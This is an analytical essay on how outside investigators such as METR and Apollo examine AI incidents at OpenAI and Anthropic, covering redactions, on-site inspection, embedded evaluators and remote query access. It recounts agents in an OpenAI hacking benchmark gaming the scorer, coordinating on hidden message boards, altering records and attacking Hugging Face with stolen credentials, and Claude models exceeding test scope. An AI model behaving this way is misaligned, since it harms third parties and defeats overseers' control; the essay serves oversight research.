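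A contract can also restrict the use of interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms under which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This restriction could hinder an incident investigation, which may depend on interviews for facts that aren't in any file.

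No contract can silence an investigator completely. US law protects people from trade secret liability if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This would help an analyst who found evidence of a crime, but not one who found recklessness that broke no law.

### What OpenAI removed

For the Hugging Face report, METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred excerpts of raw reasoning, but the public version was limited to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets where it was unsure what the original meant.

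OpenAI also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts and part of the name one agent had chosen for itself. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted a removal.

The paraphrases preserve most of the argument but make it harder to check. Suppose an agent wrote "this is probably not what they intended" and the investigator paraphrased it as "the agent recognised that the action was forbidden". Only a reader with the original could object that the agent was less certain than the paraphrase implies.

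Cotra (2026), who worked on the investigation, nevertheless thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the report got "pretty far" towards letting readers judge for themselves. Cotra expects a careful reader's interpretation to be about as good as the investigators'. That may be too optimistic, since METR published its methods but not the prompts it gave the AI agents that did much of the analysis.

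METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. It disclosed this, but readers can't see where it made the changes because, unlike paraphrases in brackets, they aren't marked.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than investigating an incident. It found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could again redact any non-public information, and this time it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

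METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them, in line with the approach to transparency it had published in October 2026. It could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

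According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers, who have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. If the evidence had clearly pointed one way, they would only have had to trust its honesty.

Anthropic does not seem to have used redaction to suppress criticism. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a finding Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was also critical,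 and Anthropic made no redactions even though it had the right to veto the whole review. These examples are reassuring about how Anthropic behaved in 2026, but less informative about what a developer would do if a report could lose it a lawsuit.

In late November the chair of a House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

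The chair replied the same day, under the same title (Byrne, 2026), that reasons for withholding material from publication do not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December. In the United States, the NTSB may give trade secret information to a congressional committee in confidence. METR has no such right to share what Anthropic redacted.

### Faster competitors or conclusions on trust

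Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial argument, but it can also be a safety argument. Someone who thinks AI development is already too fast should not want a safety report to speed it up, especially one that less careful companies will read.

Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If an incident report revealed a new idea that halved the computing needed again, a rival that adopted it would gain the equivalent of roughly eight months of the field's ordinary progress. Most details in a report would help a rival much less than this, and many wouldn't help at all.

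By the same calculation, such secrets probably lose value quickly, because rivals find the idea themselves or overtake it. A developer could agree to release the redacted passages after, say, two years. That would be too late to guide the response to the incident, but it would let outsiders check whether the investigator judged the evidence well and whether the redactions were honest. An investigator who expected this check would probably also be more careful.

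Cotra argues that outside scientists should not have to rely on an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. If investigators publish only their verdicts, nobody can easily tell a rigorous investigator from a friendly one, and a developer can choose the friendly one. Cotra also sees a benefit in competitors reading the details. Sharing information privately is legally and socially difficult for companies, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published accounts, which are often too vague for others to copy the methods.

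Both arguments have merit, and the disagreement is largely about whether a report can include the details that make AI safer without those that make it more capable. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that these details can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions in the Anthropic assessment but accepts them if METR could not otherwise have published it. Mowshowitz also endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the evidence without giving it to competitors.

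The overlap is probably smaller in most incident investigations than in the Anthropic assessment. To measure how fast a company's research was progressing, METR had to look at the research itself, including data on training and computing. An incident report mostly has to establish what the system did, what it could reach and which safeguards failed, and a rival can't use that to build a much better model. The problem is harder when the cause lies in training. METR's Hugging Face report was easier in this respect because its remit excluded how the behaviour had arisen.

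### Secrets, reputations and who decides

According to Bucknall and colleagues, a privacy problem arises whenever an outsider requires information that the developer wants to keep private. Publication enlarges the problem, because readers also need some of the evidence. But developers want to keep both trade secrets and embarrassing facts private, and they have a much weaker claim to keep the embarrassing facts out of a report.

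One way to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the developer's reputation is to ask whether the harm would come from competitors using the information or from customers, courts or regulators learning what happened. For example, competitors can't use the fact that an engineer turned off a monitor to save money. They could use the exact formula for a reward, which most readers don't need.

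A single passage may contain both a trade secret and information that embarrasses the developer. For example, it might give the formula for a reward scheme and show that the developer knew the scheme encouraged cheating but kept it because test scores went up. The report could state what the developer knew and decided, and leave out the formula. If the developer also objected to that version, it would probably be protecting its reputation.

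By this test, OpenAI had a plausible reason to remove the figures on transcript length, since they could indicate how much computing each run used. Its reason for removing part of the agent's name is less clear, although the missing part may be a number that reveals something about the scale of the experiments. The limit of thirty excerpts is harder to justify as a way to protect particular secrets, because it applies whatever the excerpts contain. Even a hundred short excerpts would be very little material for training a rival model. OpenAI may have worried more about setting a precedent, or about what the wording would reveal about its training methods. Anthropic's stated reason fits the definition of a trade secret well, but an outsider can't check whether each redaction fits that reason.

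The developer knows best which details are secret, but it also has the strongest motive to call an embarrassing fact a secret. An investigator has less reason to do that, but may not notice that a harmless-looking number would help a rival, and may hesitate to overrule a company whose cooperation it will need again.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that external evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to Reuters's sources. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it reviews and signs off reports by new ones. OpenAI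 said that it does not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

The written terms have since become somewhat better for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company can require narrow redactions from METR but cannot veto a report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That is the right distinction, but someone has to enforce it, since a developer will rarely admit that it wants to cut a passage because it is embarrassing.

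In American courts, a company that wants to keep documents confidential during a lawsuit has to show good cause, and the judge can read them privately before deciding. A contract for an incident investigation could name a retired judge or a technical expert to do the same within a few days. Another model is the law on cockpit recordings, under which the NTSB may not release the audio from a crashed aircraft but must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. A similar rule for raw reasoning would have let METR decide how many excerpts its readers needed, though the NTSB has legal powers and public accountability that METR lacks.

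A second independent reader could help by checking the redactions, even if the developer keeps the final say. METR (2026) did this in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public version, so METR could judge whether the cuts were justified. When METR writes the report itself, some other body would have to check the redactions. That body would also learn the developer's secrets, but it would need only the unredacted text and the evidence behind the disputed passages. It could read these at the developer's office without receiving a copy of the weights.

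## Inspection at the developer's premises

An on-site inspection keeps the weights and logs on the developer's own systems, so it doesn't create a second copy that could be stolen. But an investigator who works there depends on the developer for evidence, equipment and time.

METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises in the summer of 2026, when they investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They described each visit in enough detail for outsiders to judge which difficulties came from protecting OpenAI's secrets.

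### The safeguards

A developer can require investigators to use its hardware. It can block the ports on a laptop it owns, monitor the laptop and take it back at the end. This prevents the developer's files from being exposed by a careless setup on an investigator's own computer, like the personal server through which METR lost an API key.

Supervised rooms keep out phones, cameras and storage drives. The supervisors may also see which files the investigator opens, and they work for the company under investigation. This problem is common in American patent lawsuits, where companies often have to show each other their source code. The federal court for Northern California has a model order that lets the owner of the code watch the other side's experts, but only to make sure that they don't copy anything. An agreement for an incident investigation could adopt that rule and seat the supervisor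 where the screen isn't visible.

If nobody may take copies off the premises, the investigator's notes and drafts also have to go through the developer. METR's team wrote part of its first draft in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI sent the document to the team's outside accounts the next morning. A check like this can catch a trade secret before it leaves the building, but it also lets the developer see the investigator's argument before it is finished.

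Access logs record who opened which file and when. They discourage misuse and help trace a leak, but anyone who reads them can work out what the investigator suspects. The developer could deposit the logs with a third party that would open them only after a leak.

Need-to-know permissions restrict each person to the files a task requires. An investigator's needs change from day to day, and during a two-day visit a slow approval comes too late to be useful. The permissions therefore work better if the developer grants new ones within hours and has to explain any refusal in writing.

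### What can still leak

These safeguards protect weights well. Even with a hidden camera, a thief would struggle to copy a model with a trillion weights from a screen. At four characters per weight and 5,000 characters per screen, the model would fill 800 million screens, and photographing them at one per second would take about 25 years. Displaying the weights as dense machine-readable codes would make this much faster, which is a good reason to ban cameras anyway.

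Inspection at the developer's premises protects know-how badly. An investigator who reads training records for a week will remember some of how the developer trains its models. Some investigators also learn how to get past the developer's defences. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities. Someone who has done that work is a more attractive target for a spy than someone who has only read transcripts.

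Developers can ask investigators not to join or advise a rival for a while. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosure and "cool off periods" among the rules for outsiders who work in its offices. A delay can help because training secrets lose value quickly, but it does little to stop someone who intends to break the rules.

An investigator with a staff-like account is effectively another insider whom an attacker could bribe, threaten or steal a password from. In the earlier example of 50 employees, the chance that at least one steals the weights was 64%. Adding six investigators with the same access and temptations would raise it to 68%. The increase would be much smaller if the investigators could read logs but not copy weights, and most of the work in the Hugging Face case was reading logs.

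The developer's own staff are also a risk. To prepare for a visit, someone has to gather the most revealing records in one place, where they may be easier to steal than if they were scattered across the company. The developer should probably restrict access to this collection as tightly as to the originals and delete any spare copies afterwards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test in early July 2026, in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a collection of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with an impossible exercise looked for a way to cheat.

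OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

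### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three people investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They could address seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
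- How did they reason about it, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

The team could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. It had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so it had to ask staff for data and wait for it. After the incident, OpenAI had sealed the internal prototype behind about 95% of the agents, so the team could not query it. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

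METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI raised the team's processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. It also switched off the filters that had at first stopped its models from analysing material about hacking.

### Three visits

The original plan allowed one two-day visit. When the visit began, on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI provided about 80 selected transcripts and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the message board. After the team asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. There were far more entries than messages because the agents had cut their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The team interviewed about eight researchers, and the total later rose to nine.

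In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete the data was. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to carry on without it as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, explaining that the full data would take much longer to assemble.

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team had more time to study the same 285 or so transcripts. It decoded many of the files, worked out roughly when each action had happened, and began to match messages with the agents that wrote them.

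The team used this matching to test how much it was missing. If the transcripts covered all the agents, the team should have been able to trace any message on the board to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. In a sample of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

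OpenAI invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and gave it 1,196 transcripts. Staff had selected the earlier set by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. The new set came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. This time the team sampled 100 messages on any subject. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and probably the right agent for six more.

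The test is a good way to address a basic weakness of on-site inspection, which is that the developer chooses what the investigator sees. But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board, so the test is less useful against a dishonest developer. A company that deleted an agent's messages along with its transcript would leave no mismatch. Evidence from the victim is harder to fake. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts were consistent with this.

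### How the findings changed

After the second visit, the team could describe the main kinds of message and how the agents reasoned about rules they knew they were breaking. It still couldn't tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. Individual messages made little sense without the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, and the team had only a minority of those transcripts.

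On the third visit, the team was able to reconstruct several large joint projects in order. It also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a name, usually for a single agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The team had previously taken it for a stage in one of the projects. The team also found that agents had altered some of the records it was relying on.

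All the graphs in the published report, and most of the analysis, come from the last two days in the building. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the investigators would have produced a short, heavily qualified account without yet understanding how the attack was organised.

OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since it checked the team's estimate, accepted that the first selection was inadequate and supplied a better one. The investigators also had some leverage. Their draft of 7 August warned that they might have missed important events, and OpenAI may have preferred to provide more transcripts than to have that warning published. An investigator without the right to publish the limits of its evidence would have had less leverage.

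### Which limits protected secrets

Some of the restrictions kept valuable material from leaving OpenAI. Others reflected the scope, the schedule or OpenAI's own preferences.

| Limit | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| The team read the logs only in OpenAI's offices | Security |
| It had no direct access to infrastructure | Partly security, partly OpenAI's choice |
| It could not query the main model | Security, though a supervised test might have been possible |
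| It had only selected transcripts until the third visit | Time, and OpenAI's choice |
| It had six days on the premises | OpenAI's choice |
| It covered seven questions and 18 days of events | Agreed scope |
| It had no exact times for most actions | Time and computing cost |
| It relied on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts | Volume and time, perhaps also secrecy |

The rule about reading logs in the offices hindered the team relatively little. It was inconvenient, especially when a question came up between visits, but it would have allowed the team to stay for six weeks.

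The lack of direct access to infrastructure was only partly justified. The agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's systems, so the company had good reason to keep more people out while it was cleaning up. But it could have let an investigator sit beside an engineer and choose the searches. The team did something similar for one dataset, working with an OpenAI researcher to examine almost 19 million software-store entries that did not look like messages.

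On 28 July, METR published a list of what an investigation of this kind should cover. The agreement reached a day later left out some of the most important questions: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. An investigator would need the model to answer the second question properly and training records to answer the third, so OpenAI may have left those two out to protect its trade secrets. But it could have helped the team answer the first by showing it records of other incidents under the same conditions as the transcripts.

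The team could also investigate only a narrow period. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI described both at a security conference, but the team could not investigate either.

Lack of time greatly limited the inspection. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. Even if each had contained only one million, a person reading at a normal speed would have needed more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. The team therefore left most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The team ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to use much of the analysis from some of them.

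The agents doing the analysis were not reliable. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had made it sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the plan. METR found no evidence that its analysis agents lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. The analysis agents also ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

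A model from another company would have been a useful check, but OpenAI might have had to send raw reasoning to a competitor's servers to use one. It could have avoided this by running a model with openly published weights on its own machines, though setting that up would have taken time.

### The case against the exercise and the case for it

Critics called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. They objected that OpenAI had picked the dates, withheld the main model and made the investigators depend on one of the models involved. Some denied that the report was independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and could decline to invite METR or anyone else after the next incident. They argued that the company got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny, and that legislators should require investigations after serious incidents.

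METR lists most of these limits itself but still calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It notes that OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, shared over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, made busy researchers available, and provided better data when the team asked for it. METR adds that nobody could have studied so much material in six days without AI help.

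The critics are right about the power OpenAI had. It could have ended the investigation after two days, and nothing in the agreement seems to have obliged it to issue the second and third invitations. But in August OpenAI helped to show that its own first selection was incomplete, which does not fit well with the suspicion that the exercise was a cover-up. The report is fairly strong evidence about what the agents did on the main message board in one week of July, but not about how well OpenAI had supervised them, which the agreement put out of scope.

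### Longer placements at Anthropic

A developer can also host outsiders in its offices for months, so that they know the systems before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These placements also help investigators, because someone is already on site when the logs begin to expire.

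Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing information that would help rivals or criminals.

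METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. That is about 140 working days of staff time, compared with 18 on OpenAI's premises for the Hugging Face case. METR's published assessment was heavily redacted despite the extra time and access.

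Anthropic compares the placement to banking, where supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

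Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the details, but the point about authority still holds, since a bank can't send its examiners home. The point about staff is weaker, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August and can hire. The social ties may be the hardest problem to fix. People who understand frontier models well enough to investigate them often come from the same small community as the people who build them, and sharing an office for months is unlikely to weaken those ties.

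### The Claude incidents

METR also agreed to investigate the break-ins by Claude models during security tests. Its list of posts from late November 2026 contains no report on them, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so METR could have published its findings elsewhere. If the agreement's eight weeks began in September, they ended in November, but the two sides may have used the option to extend.

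An outsider's request can evidently improve a developer's own search, even before the outsider has read any files. Anthropic's first search missed a case from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and staff found it in August only because they were assembling transcripts for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that Anthropic then ran. Automatic checks looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts they flagged. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

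### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, within an agreed scope, and there is a procedure for disputes.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest placement with published details, a team of six for four months. The team will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone could detect this in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

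Several AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it does not amount to employee-level access, but is glad it exists and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well. By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so.

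Apollo could say so publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. The developer gives up no trade secrets by granting that right, and readers can judge how much to rely on a reassuring result, but Apollo still doesn't get the missing access.

An agreed scope also makes these placements less useful after an incident. A team permitted to review alignment tests would have no automatic right to see the logs of a break-in. Developers could include a clause that widens the scope when a serious incident occurs.

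### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW oversees, has a more balanced rule for sites whose owners want to hide something. A member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site on the other's territory, and the other state can't refuse. Since the site may contain military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the two sides negotiate "managed access".

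The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. But if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means. The inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received.

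Under the same rule, OpenAI could have kept the main model sealed during the Hugging Face investigation, but it would have had to give the team another way to find out how the model behaved. For example, an OpenAI engineer could have run the team's prompts on an isolated machine while an investigator watched, with the details of the model hidden. Random selection would also have been easy to apply. OpenAI could have given the team a bare list of all the transcripts and let it choose at random which to open, so that the first 80 would have been a fair sample.

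Nobody knows how well managed access works under pressure, because by 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors have practised it only in exercises and in less confrontational visits. The two sides could easily disagree about what "every reasonable effort" requires. A challenge inspection also normally lasts no more than 84 hours, shorter than the six days at OpenAI. The duty comes from a treaty, and a private investigator could write it into a contract only if the developer agreed.

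### The Toyota source-code room

A court can give experts much more time with a company's secrets than companies usually offer. Around 2010, many drivers in the United States reported that their Toyotas had accelerated without warning. NASA studied the electronics for the road safety regulator and said in 2011 that it had found no electronic fault that explained the reports, but that this did not prove there was none. Drivers and their families sued, and their experts got access to the source code that controlled the throttle.

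The experts read the code in a guarded room in Maryland. The computers had no internet connection, and the experts could not bring phones in or carry the code out. Michael Barr, a software engineer who led much of the review, worked on it with colleagues for well over a year and wrote a report of several hundred pages.

In 2013 Barr testified in Oklahoma in a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. One disputed point was the stack, an area of memory that a program uses for unfinished tasks. If it overflows, the program can overwrite other data and behave unpredictably. Barr said Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41% of the stack. NASA had relied on that figure, but the experts in the room could calculate their own, which Barr said was 94%, before allowing for some functions that could push it higher.

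Toyota denied that its software was to blame, and Barr could show only that a fault could have caused the crash, not that it did. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could add punitive damages. Barr's full report stayed confidential. The public transcript of the testimony uses the name "Task X" for one important part of the software because its real name was secret.

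The room protected the code about as well as OpenAI's offices protected the transcripts, but the experts had far more time and could return to exactly the same code month after month. A judge could also order Toyota to cooperate. A room like this would be harder to build for a large AI model, because the investigator has to run the model, which takes far more hardware than a few desktop computers. Unless someone paid for a separate cluster, the computers in the room would have to send the investigator's queries to the developer's own machines.

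## Remote query-only access

An investigator who mainly wants to run the model can query it remotely while it stays on the developer's own machines. This requires no escorts or guarded rooms, and access can continue for months, so the investigator can ask better questions as they think of them.

Queries show only what the model does now. The investigator still needs the transcripts from the incident to learn what it did then and to get the prompts to replay.

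### How often the behaviour recurs

With query access, an investigator can replay the incident's prompts many times and count how often the behaviour recurs. A single transcript can't show how rare the behaviour is. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless run one time and a break-in the next.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of runs. The chance that one run goes well is 0.99, and the chance that 300 independent runs all go well is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 runs give the investigator about a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once:

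1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the investigator sees no incidents in 300 runs, the incident rate is probably below 1%, but it could easily be 0.2%. At that rate, a product that handles a million runs a day would have 2,000 incidents daily.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

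Finding a cause takes many more runs than finding the behaviour. If deleting a suspicious sentence from the prompt cuts the behaviour's rate from 1% to 0.5%, the investigator needs about 4,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These calculations assume that the runs don't affect one another. OpenAI's agents left each other messages during the attack on Hugging Face, so 300 agents sharing a message board would count as closer to one run than to 300. The investigator also has to recreate the conditions of the incident. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, and their instructions included the false statement that they had no internet access. A replay with the safeguards on, or without the false statement, would test a different situation.

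### Access beyond plain text

Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an investigator needs, since it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000. But token probabilities only give the probability of the exact wording in the transcript, and the model may have had many other ways to do the same harm.

Raw chain of thought helps to show whether the replays reach the same action for the same reason. An agent that deletes a database because it misread the file name needs a different remedy from one that does so to hide a mistake. The most informative experiment is often to replay the first half of a run, change one message and see what the agent does next. OpenAI's public interface now prevents this. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) explains that if a user edits an earlier message,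 the interface discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI designed the rule to stop people from extracting the reasoning, but without an exemption, an investigator's replay would start without any plan the agent had formed.

A developer can provide a version without safeguards in two ways. It can switch off the filters around the model, which leaves the weights unchanged, or it can provide a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only model has different weights, so it can help show what the incident model was capable of but not what it was inclined to do. Charnock and colleagues also list access to the filters' responses, which could show whether a filter flagged the incident's prompts.

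With fine-tuning through an interface, the investigator uploads examples, the developer's machines train a copy of the model on them, and the investigator queries the result. This can test a suspected cause. If an early checkpoint starts to cheat after training on a suspect batch of examples, but not after training on a similar clean batch, the suspect batch probably contributed to the cheating. For this test, the developer has to share those examples, or at least let the investigator use them without seeing them.

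Some research tools let users send a small program along with a prompt. The program reads or changes internal values while the model runs, and returns only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, offers this for models with public weights. A developer could offer the same access to a model with secret weights, so that an investigator could look for the point in a run where a pattern associated with deception first appears.

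### Whether it is the same model

An investigator can't tell from an answer which weights produced it. The developer may have updated the model since the incident, compressed it to save money, or quietly fixed the fault. If 300 replays don't reproduce the behaviour, the investigator can't tell whether the behaviour is rare or the model is a different one. A dishonest developer could also return the answer to a different question. In tests on small models, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that this was much easier to detect with access to the model's internals (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

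A hash commitment made before or at the time of the incident helps with this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 standard. If one weight changes, the hash changes completely, and in practice nobody can work out the weights from it. The developer could deposit the hash of each model with an outside body on the day the model goes into use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes that, under international agreements on AI, developers commit to every checkpoint, its training data, and the software around the model without revealing any of them.

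A hash made a week after the incident only helps to show that nobody has altered the file since the hash was made. This is still useful when a developer seals a model, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. If the investigator receives the hash on the day of the sealing, anyone who opens the file later can check that it is the file that was sealed.

Even a hash deposited early leaves two gaps. A remote investigator can't compute the hash of the file that is running, so someone has to compute it on the developer's machines. The deposit also shows only that a model existed, not that it handled the request in question. Large developers run many models at once, and the record of which one answered comes from the developer's own logs.

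*TOPLOC*, a method for checking which model a company has run, could narrow the second gap. It records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as the model generates text. In its experiments, these fingerprints detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. If a developer stored them with its ordinary logs, someone could check months later whether a transcript came from particular weights. The checker needs the weights to repeat some of the calculation, so the check would have to take place at the developer's premises or in a secure enclave.

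### Statistical tests of identity

An investigator who has no commitment to rely on can compare the model's answers with those in the logs. Suppose the logs show that the incident model answered "yes" to a question in 70 of 100 runs, while the model the investigator can now query does so in 50 of 100. If the two were the same model with the same settings, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied a more elaborate version of this test to 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of the weights Meta had published.

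Gao and colleagues could run Meta's original weights for comparison, but an incident investigator usually has only the logs, which may contain each prompt just once. Token probabilities would help too. If the queried model assigns almost no probability to words the incident model wrote, it is probably a different model or has different settings.

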